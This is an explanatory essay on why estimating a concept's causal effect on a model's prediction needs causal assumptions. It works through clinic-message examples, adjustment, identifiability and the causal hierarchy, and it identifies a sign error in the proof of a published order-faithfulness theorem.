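# Why Estimating a Concept's Effect on a Model Requires a Causal Graph

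## Concepts, causal graphs and the effect of a concept on a prediction

A concept-based explanation of a machine-learning model is an estimate of how much a concept, meaning a property that people can name, influences the model's prediction. The concept might be a symptom in a patient's message, the gender of a job applicant or the quality of the food in a restaurant review. Such explanations differ from ones that score single words or pixels, because a concept can be expressed across a whole text rather than in any one word.

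*Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which a patient writes to an online clinic that her cough has become severe, her throat is sore and food tastes muted. A classifier (a model that assigns inputs to categories) takes the message and outputs the likelihood of several diseases. The doctor wants to know how much the cough affected this output, partly to decide which symptoms to ask about next.

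The natural way to answer is to compare this output with the one the classifier would have given had the cough been mild. Running the classifier again is easy, but the second message is hard to get because the patient wrote only one. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) points out that statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and that it remains even when every part of the network is open to inspection. The doctor also can't simply swap "severe" for "mild" and leave the rest alone. Somebody has to decide whether a milder cough would also have left the throat less sore, which is a question about the illness that inspecting the classifier can't settle.

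### From concepts to text to prediction

In this case Disease 1 causes both cough and a loss of taste, Disease 2 causes a sore throat, and a heavy cough can itself make the throat sore. The three symptoms shape what the patient writes, and the prediction depends on the text alone. Drawn as arrows, these statements form a causal graph: a directed graph without cycles in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly causes B. The same structure can be written as a set of structural equations, one for each variable:

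- Cough = g₁(Disease 1, ε₁)
- Loss of taste = g₂(Disease 1, ε₂)
- Sore throat = g₃(Disease 2, Cough, ε₃)
- Text = g₄(Cough, Loss of taste, Sore throat, ε₄)
- Prediction = f(Text)

Here f is the explained model, each g is a function nobody knows exactly, and each ε is noise, meaning whatever affects a variable from outside the graph (one patient has a sturdier throat, another tends to exaggerate). *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term data-generating process, or DGP, for the equations together with probability distributions for everything that enters from outside. The graph records only which variables appear on the right-hand side of each equation, not how strongly they act. Gat and colleagues require only the graph. Nobody could supply the whole DGP, since it includes an exact account of how patients turn symptoms into prose.

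An intervention, written do(Cough = mild), replaces the equation for cough with the constant "mild" and leaves the other equations unchanged. This differs from selecting patients who have a mild cough. Fewer of those patients have Disease 1, so fewer write about losing their sense of taste, which may affect the classifier's predictions. The intervention cuts the link from Disease 1 to cough, so loss of taste stays as common as before.

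The causal graph discussed here runs from concepts to text to prediction, so it describes the world that produces the text. Researchers usually assume such a graph in advance, for instance by relying on a domain expert, as Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues note in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026). "Causal graph" has other meanings in research on language models. Some researchers draw graphs over neurons and other internal components. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues draw one over concepts as the model represents them, running from text to concepts to prediction.

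### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A variable's place in the graph determines how an analyst should treat it. Disease 1 is a confounder, a common cause of the cough and the outcome, because it also affects the text through loss of taste. An analyst who compares messages with and without a severe cough will therefore attribute some of the effect of loss of taste to the cough. The analyst can avoid this by comparing only patients who are alike in loss of taste. The variables held fixed in such a comparison form an adjustment set, and in this graph loss of taste is enough by itself. Gat and colleagues call loss of taste the confounder, which is slightly imprecise because it does not cause the cough. It lies on the path from Disease 1 to the text, and holding it fixed blocks that path.

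Sore throat, by contrast, should not be held fixed if the doctor wants to know the cough's total effect. It is a mediator, a variable through which the cough affects the outcome. Comparing only patients with equally sore throats would leave out the part of the cough's effect that occurs through sore throat.

Sore throat is also a collider, a common effect of two variables, in this case cough and Disease 2. Among patients with sore throats, those without a cough are more likely to have Disease 2, so cough and Disease 2 are associated within this group even though they are unrelated among patients overall. In the graph as drawn, this association does not bias the estimated effect of the cough, because Disease 2 affects the text only through the sore throat. But if Disease 2 also caused a fever that patients wrote about, holding the sore throat fixed but not the fever would bias the estimate,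 so adjusting for more variables can introduce error.

### The effect of a concept, on average and for one patient

The standard measure is the causal concept effect, or CaCE. For a concept C that changes from value c to value c′, a model f and a random text X from the DGP, it is

CaCE = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′) ] − E[ f(X) | do(C = c) ]

where E stands for the average over the texts that the DGP would produce under the intervention. In the example, one imagines giving every patient a severe cough, averaging the predictions, doing the same with a mild cough, and subtracting. When the model outputs a probability for each of several diseases, the result is a list of differences, one per disease. Some authors compress the list. If the probabilities move from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), adding up the absolute changes gives 0.6, a figure that Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*,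 use to illustrate their version of the measure. It conveys the size of the change and loses its direction.

The doctor has one patient in front of her, and an average over all patients may not interest her much. The individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE, keeps the particulars of a single case. For a text x that arose with noise values ε, it is

ICaCE = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′), ε ] − f(x)

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) defined a concept's effect on a prediction for restaurant reviews. It held constant the circumstances behind a review, so the same diner on the same evening might have, say, a friendlier waiter. Toker and colleagues hold every noise term constant, including those that govern the wording. Changing one concept under this condition gives a text called the structural counterfactual. Nobody can produce this text outside a fully specified simulation, so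 researchers use an approximated counterfactual, which is a text written, generated or retrieved to stand in for it.

Both formulas let the concepts downstream of C change, so they measure the total effect. If a severe cough causes a sore throat, and the sore throat changes the prediction, that change counts towards the effect of the cough. The direct effect is the effect of C when the downstream concepts are held fixed. Gat and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 rewrite the patient's message for each effect. For the direct effect, they told it to weaken the cough and keep the other two symptoms. For the total effect, they told it to keep only the loss of taste and added that a cough could affect the throat, and one of the resulting messages also describes a milder sore throat. The classifier can return different predictions for the two kinds of message, so the two effects can differ.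 Neither is wrong, but a doctor who mistakes one for the other will be misled, and she cannot tell them apart without the arrow from cough to sore throat in the causal graph.

The original definition did not include that arrow. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) wrote equations in which a common noise source generates all the concepts together, and an intervention overwrites one and leaves the rest unchanged. They noted that this is an important assumption and might fail when concepts exclude one another. When no concept affects another, the total and direct effects are equal, so it doesn't matter which is reported.

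CaCE depends on both the classifier and the DGP. The same classifier, with the same weights, can have a different CaCE for cough in a population where coughs seldom lead to sore throats. Anyone who wants an explanation to concern only the model may reasonably find this odd.

### Faithfulness, and concepts that a model encodes without using

The usual standard for explanations is faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached that prediction. They think this may be the worst case.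 They also found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness in the literature and urged researchers to treat it as a matter of degree.

Gat and colleagues hold that a faithful explanation must not rank one concept above another whose true causal effect is larger, a condition they call order-faithfulness. This is sensible, but it covers only part of what "reasoning process" suggests. For example, a cough might raise the predicted probability of a disease in half of all messages and lower it by the same amount in the other half. Its CaCE would then be zero even though the classifier was using it.

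Interpretability researchers often study what information a model encodes by training a probe, a simple classifier, on the network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model's prediction depends on it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient cases, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous. A probe ranked a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time, but the model flagged only 65 of the 144 hazardous cases (45%) in its replies.

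These two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them means little. The probe could also use the source of a case as a clue, because physicians wrote 132 of the hazardous cases, while most of the harmless ones were real patients' messages. A probe that detected only the source would score about 83%, well below the observed 98.2%.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) provides cleaner evidence from image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the parts of the network that represent the objects, yet replacing the activations there flipped the answer. In the last layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but replacing the activations no longer affected the prediction. Something similar may hold for sensitive attributes. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for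 disease detection* (2021) reports that a chest X-ray model strongly encoded patients' sex and race, while its disease outputs showed no obvious pattern by either. This evidence is weaker because it comes from inspecting plots rather than from interventions.

An explanation of a prediction has to show what the model used to make it, which requires changing something and observing the result. The case for a causal graph of concepts is that the thing being changed here is a concept in the world, which has causes and effects of its own. Other interventions don't need such a graph. For example, researchers can replace activations inside an image model without a theory of where the images came from.

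### Where the claim comes from

Goyal and colleagues proposed CaCE to avoid mistaking correlation for causation when explaining image classifiers. If cars and bicycles often appear together in a set of photographs, an explanation method that tracks correlations may report that cars drive a classifier's "bicycle" label. It may do so even when the classifier does not rely on cars and editing them out would leave its output almost unchanged. They considered the full causal graph behind natural images too poorly understood for standard adjustment, so they trained a generative model to produce altered images. They expected this to reduce confounding but not remove it entirely.

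Feder and colleagues applied the measure to text and made the causal graph an input to the method, where it determines which concepts a modified language model should forget and which it should retain. Their example is a commentator whose choice of adjectives depends on which politician the article is about, so a sentiment classifier might be responding to either the adjectives or the politician. They held that one cannot in general answer causal questions from data alone, without some assumption about the process that generated the data. Abraham and colleagues then added the individual effect and human-edited reviews for testing estimates of it, and Gat and colleagues used large language models to write the altered texts.

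The claim under examination appears where Gat and colleagues list what their methods require. It has three parts, which need separate arguments.

The paper's strongest claim is that "causal graph specification is a requirement for accurate causal estimation", for which it cites earlier work on causal inference. It adds that the effect must be identifiable, meaning that one could in principle compute it from the observed distribution and the graph. Some graphs do not allow this, so on this account a graph is necessary but may not be sufficient.

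They then claim, based on their own theorem, that rival methods "unaware of the causal mechanism might be unfaithful". The theorem shows that such methods can fail, but not how often they do. Jacovi and Goldberg had complained three years earlier that it is too easy to disprove a method's faithfulness by counterexample, since every explanation simplifies and will fail somewhere.

A domain expert typically supplies the causal graph, and Gat and colleagues grant that this might look like a limitation that keeps their methods from being general and automatic. They reply that the effort is worthwhile in fields such as healthcare, because a clinician cannot rely on correlations to interpret a recommended treatment, and that finding concepts and graphs will gradually become more automatic. Both replies concern the work of producing a graph, but the estimate depends just as much on whether the expert's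 graph is correct.

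## Why the same data can support different effects

Gat and colleagues' strongest claim is that nobody can estimate a causal effect accurately without a causal graph. A small invented example is enough to test it. Suppose an online clinic has a large archive of messages, and every message states plainly whether the patient has a cough (C) and whether she has a sore throat (S), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each symptom appears in half of the messages. Of the messages that mention a cough, 80% also mention a sore throat; of the others, 20% do. The model gives every message a score for some disease, and the score depends on the two symptoms alone:

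f = 0.2 + 0.3C + 0.4S

The model gives a score of 0.2 to a message with neither symptom, 0.5 to one with only a cough, 0.6 to one with only a sore throat, and 0.9 to one with both. These four scores describe the model completely, and we want to use them to determine how much each symptom affects the score.

### The same messages under three causal graphs

The simplest estimate of cough's effect compares messages that mention a cough with messages that don't. Of the messages with a cough, 80% also report a sore throat, so they average 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.82. Of the messages without a cough, 20% report a sore throat, so they average 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.28. The raw contrast for cough is therefore 0.54.

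The two symptoms are equally common, so the percentages are the same in the other direction. Of the messages that mention a sore throat, 80% also mention a cough, compared with 20% of the rest. Messages that mention a sore throat average 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.84, and those that don't average 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.26. The raw contrast for sore throat is 0.58, slightly more than for cough.

Both figures describe patients who happened to have a symptom. The effect of intervening to set that symptom depends on why coughs and sore throats occur together.

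If coughing makes throats sore, giving everyone a cough would leave 80% of patients with a sore throat, and removing every cough would leave 20% with one. The average score would be 0.82 in the first case and 0.28 in the second, so the effect of cough is 0.82 − 0.28 = 0.54, the same as the raw contrast. Giving everyone a sore throat, or removing every sore throat, would not change who coughs. Half of the patients would still have a cough, so the average score would be 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35 if no one had a sore throat and 0.75 if everyone did, which makes the effect of sore throat 0.40.

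Alternatively, a sore throat may make people cough. Half of the patients then still have a sore throat when we set the cough, so the average goes from 0.40 to 0.70 and the effect of cough is 0.30. Changing sore throat from absent to present raises the share of patients who cough from 20% to 80%, so its effect is 0.84 − 0.26 = 0.58.

An unrecorded infection may also cause both symptoms, with neither symptom affecting the other. This archive would result if half of the patients were infected and each symptom appeared, independently, in about 89% of infected patients and 11% of the rest. Setting either symptom then does not change the other, and the effects are 0.30 and 0.40.

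| Why the symptoms go together | Total effect of cough | Total effect of sore throat | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough causes sore throat | 0.54 | 0.40 | Cough |
| Sore throat causes cough | 0.30 | 0.58 | Sore throat |
| An unseen infection causes both | 0.30 | 0.40 | Sore throat |
| (Raw contrast, for comparison) | 0.54 | 0.58 | Sore throat |

The archive and the model are the same in every row, but the ranking reverses depending on the direction of the arrow. Collecting more messages would not show which ranking is correct, because all three explanations predict the same proportions. Studying the model more closely would not help either, because its formula is already known. Any method that produces a single ranking from this archive and formula will violate order-faithfulness under at least one of the graphs.

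The ranking changes between graphs only if the concepts are fairly strongly associated. If the gap between 80% and 20% shrank to less than 25 percentage points, sore throat would rank first under every graph, although the sizes of the effects would still differ. If the concepts were unrelated, every graph would give the same effects.

The direct effects are the same whatever caused either symptom. Adding a cough while keeping the sore throat as it is raises the score by 0.3, and adding a sore throat while keeping the cough as it is raises it by 0.4. The arrow between the symptoms matters only for total effects, so explanations that use only direct effects may not need it. For roughly this reason, Li, Tran and colleagues (2022) chose a direct effect as their measure in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*.

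### Which variables to hold fixed

An analyst who knows the graph can get the right number out of the archive. The standard rule is the back-door criterion, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in the 1990s. A back-door path is a path between the concept and the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the concept. It creates an association between the two without being part of the concept's effect. A set of variables Z satisfies the criterion for the effect of X on Y if

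- no variable in Z is downstream of X, and
- Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y.

Z blocks a path if it contains some variable on the path that is not a collider there. It also blocks a path that runs through a collider, provided Z contains neither the collider nor anything downstream of it. When both conditions hold, the adjustment formula gives the result of the intervention:

E[ Y | do(X = x) ] = Σ_z P(Z = z) · E[ Y | X = x, Z = z ]

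The analyst sorts the cases into groups that share the same value of Z, finds the average outcome for X = x within each group, and weights these averages by each group's share of the whole population. The raw average wrongly weights each group by its share of the cases with X = x, as *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) shows by writing out both expressions.

In the graph where an infection causes both symptoms, one back-door path runs from the cough back to the infection, then to the sore throat, and through the text to the score. Holding the sore throat fixed blocks this path, even though nobody recorded the infection. Half of all patients have a sore throat, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 with a cough and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40 without one. The difference is 0.30, which is the correct effect. The raw average for patients with a cough was 0.82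 because it gave the sore-throat group a weight of 0.8 rather than 0.5.

If the cough causes the sore throat, no arrow points into the cough, so there is no back-door path to block and the raw contrast of 0.54 is correct. Adjusting for the sore throat again gives 0.30, but this answer is now wrong because the sore throat is a mediator. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) calls this overcontrol bias and adds that adjusting for a consequence of the mediator also introduces some of this bias.

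Cinelli and colleagues show that controlling for more variables can make an estimate worse, contrary to a common belief. They also show exceptions to the more careful textbook advice to control only for variables that were settled before the treatment. Controlling for some of those variables does harm, while some variables settled after the treatment are harmless to control for.

Controlling for an earlier variable can bias the estimate. Consider a different model, whose score also rises when a message sounds agitated. Suppose an infection causes coughs and tiredness, while stress causes tiredness and agitated writing. The clinic's intake form records tiredness, but patients don't write about it, and nobody records the infection or the stress. Comparing patients with and without a cough is sound if we don't control for tiredness, which is a collider because infection and stress both cause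 it. Among equally tired patients, those with a cough are more likely to have the infection and so less likely to be stressed, which makes their messages calmer. Controlling for tiredness therefore makes the cough's effect look smaller than it is.

The size of the error depends on the strength of the four arrows, and it may be too small to worry about when they are weak. Cinelli and colleagues give a formula for linear models in which every variable has a standard deviation of 1. Under that formula, the error is about 0.07 when each arrow has strength 0.5 and about 0.32 when each has strength 0.7.

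Colliders have misled researchers. Babies of mothers who smoke die more often than other babies, but among babies with low birth weight they die less often, which seemed to suggest that smoking protected them. A plausible explanation from Cinelli and colleagues is that birth defects and malnutrition also lower birth weight, so a small baby whose mother does not smoke is more likely to have one of these more dangerous problems. Holding birth weight fixed therefore compares the babies of smokers with an unusually sick group.

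The way cases enter a data set can cause the same bias before any analysis. Average heights in nineteenth-century Britain and the United States appear to have fallen while nutrition improved. One proposed reason is that the records come partly from soldiers, and tall men had better options than the army. An online clinic's records have a similar problem because they include only people who felt ill enough to write.

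Once someone has supplied a causal graph, free software can choose which variables to hold fixed, but it can't verify that the graph is correct.

### When the correct graph is not enough

Even a correct graph can leave an effect unidentifiable. Suppose, in the original example, that coughing makes throats sore and that an unseen infection also causes both symptoms. This is probably more realistic than any of the three simple graphs. The raw contrast mixes the cough's effect with the infection's. Holding the sore throat fixed would remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure, and the analyst can't hold the infection fixed because it wasn't recorded.

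The archive still limits how small or large the effect can be. Half of the patients have no cough, and we can't tell from the archive how many of them would have had a sore throat if they had been coughing, which could be none or all of them. Coughers with a sore throat make up 40% of all patients, so if everyone had a cough, the share with a sore throat would be between 40% and 90%. By the same reasoning, if nobody had a cough, the share would be between 10% and 60%. So a cough changes the share of sore throats by between −20 and +80 percentage points, and its total effect on the score is between 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.22 and 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62.

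The effect of sore throat under this graph is 0.40, which falls inside that range. So even with the correct graph, unlimited data and full knowledge of the model, we cannot tell which symptom has the larger effect. A doctor who is sure that a cough never protects anyone from a sore throat can add that assumption, which narrows the range by raising its lower limit to 0.30, but we still cannot rank the two symptoms.

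Gat and colleagues accept this limit and point to an example that Cinelli and colleagues title "Damned if you do, damned if you don't". It adds one arrow to the tiredness graph, because patients now write about being tired and the model responds to it. If the analyst ignores tiredness, the infection links the cough to the score through what patients write about their tiredness. If she holds tiredness fixed, she creates the link through stress. Cinelli and colleagues show that without further assumptions, she can't tell which choice produces the larger error.

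Adjustment is only one way to compute an effect, so an effect may still be computable when adjustment fails. In 1995 Pearl published the do-calculus, three rules for turning an expression that contains do( ) into one that contains only observed probabilities. The rules don't specify the order in which to apply them, so an analyst who failed to eliminate do( ) could not tell whether the effect was unidentifiable or she had missed a step.

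Shpitser and Pearl's *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models* (2006) gives a condition on the graph that holds exactly when an effect is identifiable, and an algorithm that computes the effect whenever the condition holds. So if the three rules can't produce an answer, no other method can produce one from the graph and the observed distribution alone. When the algorithm fails, it returns the part of the graph responsible, which *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect* (2018) describes as a hedge. Shpitser and Pearl's *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2006) extends the result to effects within a subgroup, such as the effect of a cough among patients who report a fever.

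Gat and colleagues cite this second paper when they say a causal graph is required. It is an odd citation, because both papers start from a graph and work out what follows from it. They show how much an analyst can do with a graph, and that a graph is sometimes not enough, but they don't show that she needs one, which would take a different theorem.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, sort questions into three layers. Association questions are about what one would see, such as how messages that mention a cough score on average. Intervention questions are about what would happen if somebody set the cough. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a case that went otherwise, such as how this patient's message would have scored had her cough been mild. A complete set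 of structural equations, with its noise distributions, is enough to answer all three kinds. The theorem concerns how much one can infer about the answers in a higher layer from those in a lower one.

The result has no exceptions between association and intervention. For every set of equations, there is another that produces exactly the same observed distribution but different effects. When the observed variables are related, the proof builds this second set by having a single hidden variable cause all of them, much as the unseen infection did above.

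Data can also support different effects when treatment and recovery are not associated. In one of the paper's examples, half the patients receive a treatment, and half recover whether or not they receive it. The treatment may do nothing. But suppose each patient has two hidden coins, receives the treatment if the coins match, and recovers if the first coin shows heads. Suppose the treatment would also cure patients whose first coin shows tails and second shows heads. These patients never receive it because their coins don't match, so the data are the same as if the treatment did nothing, but treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

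Effects can even change sign. In another of the paper's examples, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But only 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% would if nobody did, so an analyst who had only the survival figures would recommend a harmful drug. Patients who take the drug survive more often because doctors mostly give it to people with high blood pressure, which in this invented population occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. An analyst who knows this can use the adjustment formula to account for blood pressure and recover the 25%.

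According to the theorem, interventional facts almost never determine all counterfactuals, whereas the result for the lower step, from observation to intervention, is "never". If we draw a set of equations at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that its interventional facts determine all its counterfactuals is zero. The individual causal concept effect is a counterfactual quantity, so this matters for the doctor with one patient.

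Suppose the patient has both symptoms and a score of 0.9. If her sore throat has nothing to do with her cough, removing the cough leaves a score of 0.6, and the individual effect is −0.30. If coughs cause sore throats, removing the cough might also have removed her sore throat. We can infer from the data that 80% of people would have a sore throat with a cough and 20% would have one without, but not whether the people who would have one without a cough would also have one with a cough. Depending on how much the two groups overlap, the chance that she would still have a sore throat is anywhere from 0 to 25%, and the expected individual effect is anywhere from −0.70 to −0.60. The individual effect is therefore not identifiable, even though the graph is correct and the average effect is identifiable. But the uncertainty about the overlap is small compared with the error from choosing the wrong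 graph.

The result that associations alone do not determine the effects of interventions holds for every set of equations. The result that interventions do not determine counterfactuals holds only for "almost all" of them, so it may not apply to a particular real case, whose equations are not drawn at random. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion without assigning probabilities to equations. It shows that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of cases, a topological term for a set that is negligibly thin.

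The theorem supports Gat and colleagues' claim better than the papers they cite do, but only in a weaker form. It shows that estimating an effect requires some causal knowledge beyond the observed data. A graph can supply that knowledge, but so can a randomised experiment. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result, since much of the field works on showing which modest assumptions are enough to estimate an effect from ordinary data.

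### Causal inference without graphs

Many statisticians and economists estimate causal effects without drawing a graph. They use potential outcomes, an approach that Jerzy Neyman introduced for randomised experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended to observational data in 1974. Each patient has two potential scores, f(1) if she had a cough and f(0) if she did not. The archive contains only one, so causal inference becomes a missing-data problem. Wang and colleagues call this view "minimalist" because it requires no account of how the rest of the system works. Gat and colleagues write that a causal graph is the first requirement of any causal estimation method, but this is not literally true.

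The approach has requirements of its own, however. The important one here is ignorability, which says that among patients with the same values of some recorded variables L, having a cough is independent of the potential scores:

C ⊥ f(c) | L, for c = 0 and c = 1

The same adjustment formula as before, with L in place of Z, gives the effect if ignorability holds, each group contains patients both with and without a cough, and the observed score equals the potential score for the symptom the patient actually has. The formula predates both traditions. Wang and colleagues trace it to 1844, and epidemiologists came to know it as direct standardisation.

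Whether ignorability holds depends on the causal facts that the arrows represent. Let f(1) be the score each patient would have with a cough, and suppose L is empty. If coughs cause sore throats and nothing else links them, 80% of the non-coughers would also have a sore throat if they coughed. The average f(1) is then 0.82 for both coughers and non-coughers, so ignorability holds. If sore throats cause coughs, giving the non-coughers a cough wouldn't affect their throats, and 20% would still be sore. Their average f(1) is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.58, against 0.82 for the coughers, so ignorability fails unless the analyst includes sore throat in L. She can't use the archive to tell which case is true, because it never contains f(1) for a patient without a cough. She has to know, or assume, which symptom causes the other.

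More generally, Cinelli and colleagues write that deciding whether a variable is a good control is equivalent to deciding whether ignorability holds given that variable. Wang and colleagues describe graphs that split the treatment into two nodes, an observed one that keeps the incoming arrows and a fixed one that keeps the outgoing arrows. An analyst can read ignorability directly from such a graph.

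The two traditions differ in more than notation, though. Ignorability is an assumption about one effect, so an analyst who wants only the effect of the cough need not take a view on every other arrow. Someone who draws a full graph must take a view on all of them and has more chances to be wrong. But the assumptions in a graph are easier to judge. Most doctors could say whether coughing makes throats sore, while few could say whether coughing is independent of a hypothetical score given a list of recorded variables.

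The potential outcomes framework has its clearest advantage in a randomised experiment, where chance decides who receives the treatment, so ignorability holds by design. Researchers can't assign coughs to patients at random. Even if they randomly assign edits to messages instead, they still need to know whether coughs cause sore throats to choose the right edit for estimating a total effect.

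## A theorem on explanation methods that ignore causal structure

Gat and colleagues base their claim that rival methods "might be unfaithful" on a theorem proved in an appendix. It compares methods that use counterfactual texts with methods that have only an archive of texts, with the model's prediction and the concept's value for each. Methods with good enough counterfactuals always rank concepts correctly on average. For any method limited to the archive, there is some case in which it ranks two concepts wrongly.

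### What order-faithfulness demands

An explanation method S takes a model and a change in a concept's value, and returns a score. Gat and colleagues assume for simplicity that the model outputs a single number. Write S(C₁) for the score that the method gives to changing concept C₁ from c₁ to c₁′, and CaCE(C₁) for the true average effect of that change. The method is order-faithful for two such changes if

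E[S(C₁)] > E[S(C₂)] exactly when CaCE(C₁) > CaCE(C₂)

where E is the average over all the data sets that the DGP might have produced. "Exactly when" works in both directions, so two changes with equal effects must also have equal expected scores.

Order-faithfulness is in some ways a weak condition. Doubling every score or adding 1 to each preserves their order, so an order-faithful method can get the size of every effect wrong and give a high score to a concept with no effect. The condition also concerns expected scores, so a method can satisfy it and still misrank the concepts in the analyst's one data set. Toker and colleagues later turned order-faithfulness into a benchmark metric by checking whether the differences between scores have the right sign.

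The definition uses signed effects, so a change that lowers the prediction by 0.5 ranks below a change that does nothing, although most people would say the first change matters more.

### Counterfactuals that are right on average

Suppose a text x has the value c for some concept, and write x(C = c′) for its structural counterfactual with the value c′. A substitute text x̃ is an approximated counterfactual if

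f(x̃) = f(x(C = c′)) + ε, with E[ε] = 0

so the model's prediction for the substitute may be off in any one case, but the errors must average out to zero. For the value that the text already has, the original prediction stands and there is no error. The method's score is the average, over all texts in the data, of the prediction with c′ minus the prediction with c.

The proof that such a method is order-faithful is short. Averaging over texts removes the errors and leaves the average prediction for the structural counterfactuals, which equals the average prediction under the intervention, E[f(X) | do(C = c′)]. The same holds for c, and subtracting one average from the other gives CaCE. Since the expected score of every change equals its true effect, the expected scores are in the right order.

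Almost all of this follows from the definition, because requiring errors to average zero means requiring the estimate to be right on average. The proof does not show how to obtain such texts.

The definition doesn't require the substitute to resemble the original. In a toy example from Gat and colleagues, a restaurant review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. A possible substitute for the same review with good service is a review of a different restaurant that praises its pizza, cozy atmosphere and service. It is a poor guess at what this diner would have written, but the definition allows it if such mismatches cancel out over many reviews.

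Larger errors take more texts to cancel out. Suppose two concepts have effects of 0.3 and 0.1 on every text, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. An analyst with one text would rank the concepts wrongly about 32% of the time. With ten texts, this falls to about 7%, and with fifty it is negligible. Gat and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why it helps to generate several counterfactuals for each text and average the predictions.

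Averaging doesn't remove bias, which is error in the same direction each time. Bias can change the ranking of two concepts only if their biases differ by more than their effects do. *TimeSAE* (2026) extends the result in this direction for models of time series. It builds counterfactuals with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an input with a few active features and reconstructs it from them, and it guarantees the correct order when the combined errors are smaller than the causal effects. Taken literally, that condition is too weak. If the effects are 0.30 and 0.28, errors of 0.05 are much smaller than either effect but can still reverse the order, so the combined errors must be smaller than the gap between the effects.

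### A hidden cause that always accompanies the concept

The other half of the theorem concerns what Gat and colleagues call non-causal explanation methods. For each text in the data, such a method takes only the text, the model's prediction, and the value of the concept it is scoring, and it may process them in any way. The simplest example is the raw contrast.

The theorem states that for every DGP there is a slightly modified DGP, a model and a pair of concept changes for which a non-causal method is not order-faithful. The proof changes the effects while leaving every triple unchanged, so the method has to return the same scores as before, and those scores can't be right in both cases.

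Take a clinic where half of the patients have a cough (C₁) and, independently, half have a fever (C₂). The model's score for a message is

f = 0.2 + 0.3C₁ + 0.1C₂

Neither symptom affects the other, so the effects are 0.3 for cough and 0.1 for fever. The difference between them, which the proof calls d, is 0.2. Assume that the method ranks cough above fever, as the raw contrast does. (If it doesn't, it has already failed and there is nothing left to prove.)

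The construction adds an unrecorded variable C₀ that causes the cough. Every patient with C₀ = 1 coughs, and no other patient does. Half of the patients have C₀ = 1, so coughs remain as common as before, and nothing downstream of the cough changes. The construction requires that C₁ have no causes among the other concepts, and a graph without cycles always contains at least one such concept. When a concept has more than two values, Gat and colleagues give C₀ three values: one for c₁, one for c₁′ and one for all other values.

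Next comes a new model:

f′ = f + 0.4 · 1{C₁ = 0} − 0.4 · 1{C₀ = 0}

Here 1{ } equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false, and 0.4 is 2d. In the archive, patients without a cough are exactly the patients with C₀ = 0, so the two added terms always cancel and f′ gives every message the same score as f. The two models differ only in cases that never occur, as these scores for patients without a fever show:

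| Cough | Hidden cause | Occurs in the archive | Score from f | Score from f′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Yes | No | Never | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | Never | 0.2 | 0.6 |

An intervention produces the cases that the archive lacks. If we give every patient a cough, half of them still have C₀ = 0, because changing an effect does not change its cause. f then averages 0.55 (0.5, plus an average of 0.05 from the half who have a fever). The hidden-cause term subtracts 0.4 for half of the patients, or 0.2 on average, so f′ averages 0.35. If we remove every cough, f averages 0.25. The cough term adds 0.4 for everyone and the hidden-cause term again subtracts an average of 0.2, so f′ averages 0.45. The effect of cough on f′ is therefore 0.35 − 0.45 = −0.1.

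The effect of fever is still 0.1. Giving patients a fever doesn't separate the cough from its hidden cause, so the two added terms still cancel. Fever now has the larger effect, but the method gets the same triples as before, so it still ranks cough first.

In general, the construction lowers the effect of C₁ by 2d, which leaves it d below the effect of C₂:

CaCE′(C₁) = CaCE(C₁) − 2d = CaCE(C₂) − d

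### A sign error in the proof

The preprint prints the two added terms with the opposite signs:

f′ = f − 2d · 1{C₁ = c₁} + 2d · 1{C₀ = 0}

The proof doesn't work with these signs. Changing C₁ from c₁ to c₁′ lowers the first indicator from 1 to 0, which removes a penalty of 0.4. The effect of cough therefore rises to 0.7 instead of falling to −0.1, and the ranking doesn't change. The mistake is in the line that computes the new effect, which treats this indicator as rising by 1 when it falls by 1.

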